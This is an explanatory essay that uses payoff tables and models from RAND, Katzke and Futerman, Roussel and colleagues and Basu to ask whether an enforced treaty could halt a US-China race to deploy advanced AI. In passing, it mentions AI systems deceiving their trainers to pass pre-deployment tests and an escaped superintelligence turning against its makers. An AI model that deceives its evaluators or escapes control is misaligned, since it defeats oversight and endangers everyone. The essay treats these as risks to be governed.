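# Can a treaty enforced by the threat of force stop a race to deploy AI?

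## What is the race to deploy AI, and what would a treaty have to do?

A race to deploy artificial intelligence (AI) is a contest in which companies or states put powerful AI systems to use faster, and less safely, than they would if their rivals held back. The companies at the front are few. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; in China, Zhipu and Tencent are among the developers pushing towards more capable models. Behind them stand two governments that treat the technology as a matter of national power. Most of the treaties that people have proposed concern superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. (Since September 2026 the American government has also used "super intelligence" as its official name for AI in general, which invites confusion. The treaties are about the narrower thing.)

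The heads of AI companies disagree about how fast to go. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged developers to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. The heads of Meta and the AI chipmaker Nvidia want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. An executive who favours slowing down but keeps building is not necessarily a hypocrite. The essayist Holden Karnofsky argues in *Racing through a minefield* (2022) that whoever pushes AI forward too fast may cause a catastrophe, but whoever goes too slowly may leave it to someone less cautious.

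The US government mainly fears losing its lead over China. President Trump gave that as his reason for rejecting a slowdown, and the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it licenses some sales, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. The Chinese government's fears are less clear. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do, which suggests a fear of being the slower side in a war. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, also expressed fear of the technology itself, warning that AI in a phase of runaway improvement could develop goals at odds with human ones and threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown, as the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*,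 and it may express the journal's view more than a change of policy.

### Developing a system and deploying it

Developing an AI system means designing, training and testing it, while deploying it means putting it to use where it affects the world, including inside the organisation that built it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts a system as deployed once it leaves the laboratory and gains real influence. Other things equal, it is better for a system to fail before deployment than after, because developers control it more tightly during testing and it can do less harm. Some tests therefore try to provoke bad behaviour. Even a system that passes its tests may fail after deployment, either because it deceived its trainers or because it encounters inputs and opportunities that no test anticipated.

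A race is most likely to reduce safety at the decision to deploy, because rivals can catch up while testing continues. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that if being first brings an advantage, actors may hastily put capable systems into military command, logistics and intelligence roles, and that the temptation grows if the safer system is slower or less capable. This is conjecture, and the paper also notes that actors in a conflict may instead become more careful about handing crucial tasks to systems they cannot predict.

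A company can use an AI system for its own work, including AI research, well before selling it, so a treaty that covered only public release would miss that use. Some writers go further and count starting a training run that will probably produce advanced AI as deployment. That stretches the word, but the treaty would then apply while others can still object.

### Payoffs, dominant strategies and equilibria

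Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides terms for describing the race. For example, two bakeries on the same street might each be deciding whether to open on Sundays. The numbers are each bakery's weekly profit in hundreds of pounds.

| | Bakery B closes | Bakery B opens |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery A closes | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
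| Bakery A opens | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If both bakeries open seven days a week instead of six, they share roughly the same customers but pay more wages. If only one opens on the seventh day, it takes business from the other.

Each number is a payoff, the total value of an outcome to a player. Bakery A does better by opening if B closes (13 against 10) and also if B opens (8 against 6). Opening is therefore A's dominant strategy, the choice that is best whatever the other side does. The same holds for B, so both open. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A bakery that went back to closing would drop from 8 to 6. Yet each would get 10 if both closed. In the broad sense, a coordination problem is any situation in which separate choices leave everyone worse off than a joint choice would. Analysts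 in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* see the two countries as facing such a problem, racing each other towards a cliff that both would go over.

A game can have an equilibrium even if no player has a dominant strategy. Suppose the street is so quiet on Sundays that a bakery opening alone earns only 9. Each baker now prefers to close if the other closes (10 against 9) and to open if the other opens (8 against 6), so both closing and both opening are equilibria. Each baker's choice depends on what they expect the other to do, so a believable promise might be enough to keep both shut. In the original table a promise achieves nothing, because each baker gains by breaking it.

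States' payoffs are much harder to quantify than a week's takings, because they include security, prestige, money and the chance of a disaster, and two governments may weigh these quite differently. A small change in one payoff can change the kind of game being played, so any claim about what kind of game the AI race is depends on estimates that nobody can check very well.

### The rival AI deployment problem

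In AI governance, the rival AI deployment problem is the question of what a government should do when it has convincing evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and thinks this would threaten its interests or values. Convincing here means that the evidence puts the probability above 75%. The government can accept the deployment, seek an agreement before the rival deploys, or threaten coercion.

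Acquiescence means letting the rival go ahead, perhaps after some attempts at persuasion. This avoids a conflict now, but it lets one state alone decide how much safety is enough and what the system is for, and that state may entrench its own values for a very long time. Poorer and weaker countries may have no other option. Great powers rarely accept such a prospect calmly. The political scientist Graham Allison examined sixteen cases in which a rising power challenged a leading one and found that twelve ended in war. There are counterexamples, such as the United States, which built both the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb before the Soviet Union did and did not attack in either interval. But the United States was ahead, and a state that expects to fall behind for good has a stronger motive to act.

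An agreement before deployment would need at least two clauses. The first would forbid deployment until the developer had shown that the system is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its makers intend. The second would limit what the system may be used for, which could be hard to negotiate. Most governments would accept medical research and reject a system built to spread a rival's ideology, but research in fundamental physics could lead to both new energy sources and new weapons. Even after agreeing on the terms, each side would have to convince the other that it was complying.

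Two years is also a short time for diplomacy. Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1968 and states signed it in 1972; New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took about two years. These precedents show how quickly governments can act when the leading powers want a deal. Broader talks can take much longer. The United Nations has been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalls in an interview with Goldberg, *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva agreed only to spend two more years on a possible accord, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Washington and Beijing have so far only agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence,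 Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Coercion can mean sanctions, covert sabotage (including cyberattacks) or, in the extreme case, military strikes. It is attractive because a state can try it without anyone's consent. But sanctions hurt a rich and powerful state less than a weak one, and both sanctions and sabotage tend to delay a determined government rather than stop it. When one measure fails, a harsher one becomes tempting, and the two sides may end up in a war that neither intended.

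A treaty enforced by the threat of force combines an agreement with coercion. A state on the point of winning has little reason to sign away its lead, but it might do so if other states would band together against it should it refuse. The treaty specifies what the threatened state must do to be left alone, which a bare threat may not. The parties still have to agree on terms and check compliance, and if the threat fails, they still have to choose between backing down and escalating.

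This rests on four assumptions, some of which hold up better today than others. The first is that advanced AI arrives suddenly, as a single system. If many systems improve step by step, there may be no single point at which a rival's deployment becomes intolerable. The second is that states are the main players. This fits the United States poorly at present, because the government depends on private firms to assess and control their own systems, according to a report summarised in IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The third is that some states worry about a rival's deployment, which is easy to accept now.

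The remaining assumption, that states know how far a rival's programme has got, is the most important. Governments have badly underestimated and overestimated rivals' weapons programmes before. The first Soviet atomic bomb came sooner than Washington expected, and Western intelligence failed to discover the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s and 1980s. The United States also overestimated how close Nazi Germany was to a bomb, and in the late 1950s it believed in a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. An AI project could be hidden among ordinary work in data centres, and it could advance faster than analysts can follow. A government may act too late if it underestimates its rival, or race or attack needlessly if it overestimates it.

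### What an enforced treaty must contain

Suppose the town forbids Sunday opening and fines a bakery £400 each time it breaks the rule. A bakery now earns 9 by opening and 10 by closing if its rival closes, and 4 by opening and 6 by closing if its rival opens. The fine makes closing the dominant strategy, even though the bakers are no more generous than before.

For this to work, the town needs a rule, a way to detect breaches, a penalty that outweighs the gain, and someone willing to impose it. These depend on one another. If the inspector notices only half of the Sunday openings, the average fine falls to £200, and opening alone is worth 11, which is again more than closing. If the inspector is the baker's cousin, he or she may not impose the fine, whatever its size.

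An AI treaty might limit compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends a compute threshold above which development would require rigorous oversight. This rule would apply before a system is deployed. Stricter proposals would ban the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, and have signatories act against projects in countries outside the treaty. The 2025 review's proposals for verifying compliance include audits of models, information security and company governance, overseen by an international network of AI safety institutes.

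The penalty could be anything from sanctions to an air strike. However severe it is, it deters a violation only if the threat is credible, meaning the target believes the others will carry it out.

A government can regulate, inspect and fine companies without their consent, but it has to be willing to. The White House accord that six American technology companies signed in September 2026 creates no enforceable federal requirements, as IANS notes, and Trump has said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. Congress could decide otherwise, and at least one member, Yassamin Ansari, has called for it to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

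No world government exists to enforce a treaty between states. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto such measures. The parties to a treaty would therefore have to judge and punish violations themselves, and the two states best able to do so are also the two most likely to be in the race.

No such treaty exists. The Brussels Times reported that in November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to create a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027. According to VOA, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but no written statement included it.

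## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who write about AI treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, the game that the two bakeries played in the first table, with racing in place of Sunday opening. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would probably be very unstable, because the incentive to break out of it would be too great. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him in order to disagree. On its account the race is more likely a trust dilemma, like the bakeries' choice on the quiet street, where each would stay closed if it expected the other to. (Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together.)

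In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty needs penalties or rewards large enough to change the payoffs, while in a trust dilemma it mainly has to give each side reason to believe the other will keep its word.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presented the first formal model of the race. It appeared as an Oxford technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so every team has a reason to take fewer. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other. One explanation is that a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that taking fewer precautions could put it ahead.

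### RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, reduces the race to one choice by each of two states. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, a lower threshold than superintelligence.

Two states each choose once between Baseline and Accelerated, without knowing the other's choice. Baseline means developing AGI at an ordinary pace, and Accelerated means going faster and putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one state develops AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B, the value of adopting technology its rival built. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates,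 both states' payoffs fall by c, which represents the danger of losing control of the system, of misuse and of war.

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. The table gives what one state can expect.

| What the two states do | The state's expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, the rival does not | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
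| The rival accelerates, it does not | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |

If its rival stays on Baseline, a state that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Coming first instead of second is worth A − B, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 in the example. Accelerating also imposes a loss of c, which neither state would otherwise bear. It therefore leaves the state better off if and only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

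If the rival accelerates, accelerating too raises the state's chance of being first from x to 0.5. The gain is again 1.6, but now the state incurs c whatever it does, so accelerating is always the better reply.

When c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by accelerating whether its rival stays on Baseline (6.6 rather than 6) or accelerates (5 rather than 3.4), so both accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both stayed on Baseline. When c is 3, a state does better by staying on Baseline if its rival does (6 rather than 4.6), but by accelerating if its rival accelerates (3 rather than 1.4). Both staying on Baseline and both accelerating are therefore equilibria, which makes the game a trust dilemma. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

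The same numbers determine how much trust the second game requires. A state that accelerates gains 1.6 whatever its rival does, but loses c only if the rival would have held back. Baseline is therefore the better choice if c multiplied by the probability that the rival holds back is more than 1.6. That probability must be above 20% when c is 8, above 53% when c is 3, and above 94% when c is 1.7. A trust dilemma with c just above 1.6 would therefore be nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

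The line also moves a good deal when the inputs change, and nobody can measure one of those inputs, x, for a technology that does not exist yet. If a lone Baseline state still came first 45% of the time, the line would fall from 1.6 to 0.4, and even c = 1 would give a trust dilemma. If it came first only 10% of the time, the line would rise to 3.2, and c = 3 would give a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues list many other simplifications, such as giving both states the same payoffs and assuming that both see them the same way. In reality, the second mover might do better than the first by learning from its mistakes. Haste could also cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the hasty state down. In a repeated version of the model, states choose again each round until someone builds AGI, and the prospect of later rounds can give them a reason to hold back.

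The most doubtful assumption seems to be that c stays the same whether one state accelerates or two. Suppose one reckless project lowers everyone's payoff by 1 and two together lower it by 4. A state facing an accelerating rival would then get 3.4 by holding back and only 2 by accelerating too, so it would hold back, although it would still accelerate against a restrained rival. This is the game of chicken, in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other. RAND's appendix treats chicken as unrealistic, but only because it holds c fixed. The danger for a treaty in this game is that each state tries to be the first to commit to racing, hoping the other will give way.

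### The argument for a trust dilemma

RAND's model leaves open which side of the line the world is on. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to settle this using the beliefs of people who want the United States to race. Supporters of racing believe that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear power. They also assume that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and claim that anyone who holds them should fear the race.

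One reason is that racing could provoke a war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have a motive to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes that it hoped to keep limited. The racing state could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what was coming, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but that would be hard at the necessary scale. Rivals might also choose not to attack because they expected to win, in which case the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

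The danger of losing control also grows with the power that the winner is expected to gain. A system that could defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped their control. It would also have to improve quickly enough that rivals couldn't catch up, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control. Even a system that obeyed its makers would let a few people dominate their fellow citizens as well as foreigners, so an American project might destroy the democracy that its supporters want to defend.

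Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would rather have no superintelligence than race for it, and that each would hold back if it trusted the other to. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for the state it beats. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. Even very imperfect inspections might provide that much confidence.

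However, another example in the same paper is much less hopeful. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control. It expects a 20% chance that China will go ahead if it stops, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control. Racing then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and stopping carries a 20% chance, so the United States races, even though it thinks China would probably hold back. It would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back. The example leaves out the risks of war and the concentration of power. If these raised the total risk of racing to 30%, 70% confidence would be enough. The size of the dangers therefore matters at least as much as which game the race is.

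*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a formula for how high the risk of losing control must be before holding back is better than building alone. W is the value of winning with a controlled system, D is the loss if the winner's system escapes control, and p is the probability of such an escape. If nobody builds, everyone gets zero. A state that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD, which is less than zero if p is greater than W ÷ (W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, this threshold is 10%. Hunter Ash, a writer quoted in the essay, claimed that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50%. A threshold that high would require catastrophe to be less bad than victory is good, which few people believe about human extinction.

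The cost of being beaten does not appear in this formula, but it matters in RAND's model, where a higher cost lowers B and so increases A − B. The models differ because they define restraint differently. RAND's Baseline states still build AGI, only more carefully, and one of them will come second, whereas restraint in the essay's model means that nobody builds it, so nobody is beaten. A treaty that only slows the race therefore leaves each state with a motive to cheat, because it fears losing the slower race. A complete halt would remove that fear unless a state suspected its rival of cheating.

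Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on whether states care above all about survival, as Katzke and Futerman assume. A government that only wants to be safe gains little from a victory it doesn't need, but one that wants to dominate others or spread its values has a larger W and may be tempted to build even if it is certain its rival has stopped.

### How much is winning worth?

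Winning the race may be worth less than racers expect. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that building AGI first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Such an advantage might require AI many steps ahead of the rival's, but the leader is only one or two steps ahead. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. The rival can copy the leader's methods, train its own model on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, on which only level five would stop a determined attack by a leading state. A rival about to lose could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

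They admit that none of this is conclusive. AI could help companies improve their defences, or speed up its own development so much that a small lead became a large one. They respond to the second possibility that runaway improvement would also make the leading state more likely to lose control of its system, which would leave it with no advantage to use.

In RAND's model, a smaller prize means a smaller gap between A and B. If the second mover got 6 instead of 2, the dividing line would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and the game with c = 1 would change from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma. But this argument does not combine easily with Katzke and Futerman's. If AGI brings no decisive advantage, rivals have less reason to go to war over it, and an escaped system may be less dangerous too. If this lowered c to 0.5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

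Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their own conclusion in a series of payoff tables. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and the state it beats gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers of racing, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because of their doubts about the prize. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the sense that a state now gets 3 either way if its rival is restrained. It still does better by racing if its rival races (1 against 0), so it never does worse by racing. Their case would be stronger if they also lowered the lone racer's payoff for the dangers of racing, as RAND does, since one reckless project can cause a catastrophe by itself. Lowering it by one more unit, to 2, would make restraint the better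 reply to restraint.

### Four possible worlds

The discussion so far has treated the two states as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for one state being ahead. Their paper is a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In this model each state either pauses, which brings maximum safety, or races. If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W = 1 and as much as the winner if W = 0. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a harm C, which can be larger than the value of winning. Armstrong and colleagues' model did not allow this, so no catastrophe in it could be worse than subjection to a bitter enemy. The two remaining variables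 are the capability gap, which is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard, and technological uncertainty. In the formulas, greater uncertainty reduces how much a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

Roussel and colleagues find four "worlds", which differ in which choices are stable. If two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 in the paper's units), the paper's formulas give the following boundaries.

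- In Preemption, both states race. This happens if C is below about 1.6, that is, if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between equals, this world is a prisoner's dilemma.
- In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise. This is the trust dilemma, and it covers values of C from about 1.6 to 8.9.
- In Safe Harmony, a state pauses even if its rival races, because adding to the danger would be worse than losing. Here C is above 8.9.

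(The lower boundary happens to match the 1.6 in the RAND example, but the units are different.)

The fourth world, Subversion, appears only when one state is ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both paused. The laggard can raise its chances from 12% to 38% by racing while the frontrunner pauses. If C is 2, the laggard prefers to race, but the frontrunner prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway. A treaty would then have to restrain one side much more than the other.

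*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with human players that gives this some support. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. The experiment suggests that being behind can make people reckless, but a simplified race cannot put players' survival at stake, so it is weak evidence of how a government would weigh a catastrophe.

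A smaller prize or greater uncertainty makes restraint easier. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, the boundary between Preemption and Trust drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that boundary by about the same amount, and also lowers the start of Safe Harmony from 8.9 to 2.2. When the outcome is more uncertain, cutting corners does less to improve a state's chances, so there is less reason to do it. States may therefore become more willing to race as the route to superintelligence becomes clearer.

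All these figures depend on the assumption that a winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time and a winner that paused never does. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents in one large survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The model depends on how much pausing would reduce the risk, which these surveys do not measure. If racing carried only a 5% risk, the Trust world would not begin until C was about 2.9.

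The model's "moratorium" also makes the race safer without stopping it. If both states pause, one still wins and the other loses, just as with two Baseline states in RAND's model. The results therefore probably understate how attractive a real halt would be to a state that fears defeat.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, and the possible outcomes are similar. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and if the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, a disaster may strike that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At middling levels, racing and pacing (keeping roughly in step with safety research) are both equilibria, and at high levels racing is not. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier, but a racing equilibrium could remain even if safety research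 could almost keep up with firms at full speed. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, and concern for anyone else would make them more willing to slow down.

### Does whoever wins also lose?

A race can be a trust dilemma even if the winner does better than it would have under mutual restraint. In the RAND example, the winner of a reckless race gets 10 − c, and mutual restraint gives each state 6. If c is between 1.6 and 4, the winner gets more than 6, but racing against a restrained rival still has a lower expected payoff than mutual restraint because the state might not win. Katzke and Futerman call the race self-defeating, and opponents of racing often go further and say that whoever wins also loses, which is true in this example only if c is above 4.

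If c is above 4, even a state certain to win would prefer mutual restraint. The case for restraint would then be much stronger, because it would no longer depend on anyone's estimate of x. Suppose racing adds a 10% chance of catastrophe. The expected loss, c, is above 4 if the catastrophe is worse than −40, or four times as bad as winning is good. Many people would consider extinction far worse than that, but they might not agree that the chance is 10%.

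The dangers threaten different people. Losing control of a superintelligence would harm both the winner and the loser of the race. War would too, though a government may convince itself that it can keep a war small. Concentration of power, however, may benefit the people who decide whether to race. An authoritarian ruler might count control over the whole population as part of the prize. Citizens of the winning country could lose a great deal without their government taking that loss into account.

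The best part of the self-defeat argument is the claim that the danger grows with the prize. RAND's model treats the prize, A, and the danger, c, as independent, which the paper lists as a limitation. In the example, each extra unit of A raises the dividing line by 0.2, so a greater prize makes restraint easier only if c rises by more than a fifth as much. Such a rise seems plausible for loss of control, since the same powers that would defeat an enemy could be used against their makers. It is less obvious for the chance of war, which also depends on what the enemy believes.

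### What governments believe about the risk

Governments act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. Supporters of the race can therefore accept that winning recklessly would be a loss for the winner and still expect states to race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Leaders may also have personal reasons to hurry. One commenter on the online essay observed that superintelligence might let an individual decision-maker live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

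Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived risk is rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the American executive order on AI safety later that year, and the declaration on the risks of advanced AI that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park. These events show that governments noticed the danger, but not that they now fear it more than losing the race. Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and his rejection of a slowdown in 2026 suggests that the US government still fears China more than it fears AI.

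Better information about the danger might not be enough either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* attributes unsafe choices to competition, which makes taking the risk more valuable, as well as to any underestimate of the risk. Likewise, when c is 1 in RAND's model, both states understand the cost perfectly and still accelerate.

Disagreement is even more damaging. Suppose one state believes c is 1 and the other believes it is 3. The first accelerates whatever its rival does. The second would have preferred mutual restraint, but it knows the first will accelerate, so it does too, since 3 is better than 1.4. One unworried state is therefore enough to start the race, and the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one is unworried. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes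 in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were presumably far from the frontier, but even if only five rivals matter and each is independently 90% likely to hold back, there is only a 59% chance that all five will.

Both states may race even if they agree about c. Suppose both believe c is 3, but each thinks the other is equally likely to believe it is 1 or 3. Each then expects the other to hold back with a probability of at most 50%, which is less than the 53% it needs to hold back itself, so both race. Each could try to prevent this by announcing its fears, as the *Qiushi* article on runaway AI may have been meant to do. But a government hoping to slow its rival down would have a reason to publish the same article even if it was not frightened.

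## Why might rivals keep bringing their deployment dates forward?

Each state in RAND's model chooses once between two speeds. A developer setting a deployment date has many more options. It can cut testing by a month, a week or a day, and its rival can do the same in reply. The Traveller's Dilemma, a game the economist Kaushik Basu invented in 1994, shows where a series of small cuts can lead.

In Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*, Basu describes two travellers, Lucy and Pete, whose identical antiques have been damaged by an airline. The airline's manager doesn't know what the antiques cost, so he asks each traveller to write down a price in whole dollars, from 2 to 100, without consulting the other. If the numbers match, he pays each traveller that amount. If they differ, he pays both the lower number, but adds $2 for the traveller who wrote it and takes $2 from the other.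 If Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, Lucy gets $48 and Pete gets $44.

If both write 100, each gets $100. But if Lucy expects Pete to write 100, she should write 99, which pays $101. Pete can work this out too, so perhaps she should expect 99 from him and write 98, which pays $100 instead of the $99 she would get by matching him. The same reasoning applies at each lower number until 2, where neither can go lower and each gets $2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Basu did not think sensible people would end up there. "All intuition seems to militate against all formal reasoning," he wrote in 1994, as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Traveler's Dilemma* (2013).

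If the travellers could write only 2 or 3, they would be playing a prisoner's dilemma. Lucy would do better by writing 2 whatever Pete wrote, getting $4 rather than $3 if he wrote 3, and $2 rather than $0 if he wrote 2. With the full range, Lucy's best number depends on Pete's. If he writes 50, she should write 49, which pays $51, whereas 2 would pay only $4. She therefore has to guess what he will do, which she would not need to do in a prisoner's dilemma. She ends up at 2 only if she thinks that Pete is reasoning the same way, that he thinks she is too, and so on for nearly a hundred steps. Basu suggests that arms races also proceed through small steps that each make the outcome worse.

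### Two developers and twelve months of testing

Suppose two developers each plan between 1 and 12 months of testing. Both score the lower of the two numbers, because the first system deployed exposes both to its dangers, however long the other developer keeps testing. The earlier deployer also gains 2 points, perhaps in customers or military strength, and the later one loses 2. The example is only illustrative, because it assumes that every month of testing adds the same amount of safety, and nobody knows how many months of safety a lead is worth.

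The table gives one developer's payoff when its rival plans 12 months.

| The developer's own plan | Payoff if the bonus is 2 | Payoff if the bonus is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| One day less than 12 months | 13.97 | 12.47 |
| 11 months | 13 | 11.5 |
| 10 months | 12 | 10.5 |
| 1 month | 3 | 1.5 |

If the developers can change their plans only by whole months and the bonus is 2, a developer that plans 11 months gets 13 instead of 12. The rival's best reply is to plan 10 months, which gets it 12 instead of 11, and the two keep undercutting each other until both plan 1 month. Each then gets 1, although each would have got 12 if both had kept to the original plan.

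If the bonus is only 0.5, a developer that cuts its testing from 12 months to 11 gets 11.5 instead of 12, so both developers stay at 12. But they would also stay at 3 months if they started there, because a developer that tested for 12 months while its rival tested for 3 would get 2.5 instead of 3. Every shared plan from 1 to 12 months is an equilibrium, so this is a trust dilemma with twelve possible outcomes instead of two. A small bonus keeps developers from moving their dates forward, but if they have already moved to 3 months, they would need an agreement to return to 12. Neither would then have a reason to break it.

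If developers can move their dates by single days, a bonus of 0.5 is enough to make them start bringing the dates forward again, because cutting one day loses about 0.03 in testing and gains 0.5. Going from 12 months to 1 takes about 330 such cuts, and each seems to the developer making it to lose almost nothing. When developers start from equal plans, a cut benefits the one making it whenever the bonus is larger than the value of the testing given up. So if they can make small enough cuts, any bonus gives them a reason to cut.

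This assumes that a lead of one day earns the whole bonus. If the bonus instead grew by 0.5 for each month of lead, a developer that cut one day would gain about 0.017 and lose 0.03, so both developers would stay at 12. Commercial AI probably works more like this, since customers rarely choose a product because it came out a day earlier. A one-day lead would earn the whole bonus if the first developer had a superintelligence that could disable every rival project within hours. The temptation to make small cuts therefore depends on the first developer gaining a decisive advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt.

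A developer also needs to know its rival's date to undercut it by a day. Suppose that the bonus is 0.5 and the rival might deploy at any time in a four-month window centred on the developer's own date. Going a day earlier raises the chance of being first by less than one percentage point. The expected gain is about 0.008, while the average loss from less testing is about 0.017, so the developer keeps its date. If the window were only one month long, the developer would benefit from going a day earlier. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger grew as the teams learned more about each other.

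A treaty could also make the steps larger. If it allowed developers to deploy new systems only in January and July, a developer that wanted to go earlier than its rival would have to give up six months of testing, and a bonus of 2 would no longer be enough to justify that. But someone would have to detect and punish any developer that deployed in another month.

### How people play the game

C. Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt published the best-known experiment on the Traveller's Dilemma in 1999. Economics students at the University of Virginia received $6 plus whatever they won. They could claim from 80 to 200 cents, and the bonus and penalty varied between 5 and 80 cents. In theory, the only equilibrium is a claim of 80 cents, whatever the bonus. But according to Scientific American, the average claim was 180 cents when the bonus was 5 cents and 120 cents when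 it was 80 cents. When students played repeatedly, their claims fell towards 80 cents if the bonus was large and rose towards 200 cents if it was small.

One reason may be that trusting the other player costs more when the penalty is large. A student who claims 200 against a rival's 199 gets 194 cents if the penalty is 5, and 119 if it is 80. A student who is unsure about the other will therefore claim less as insurance, without working through the whole chain of reasoning.

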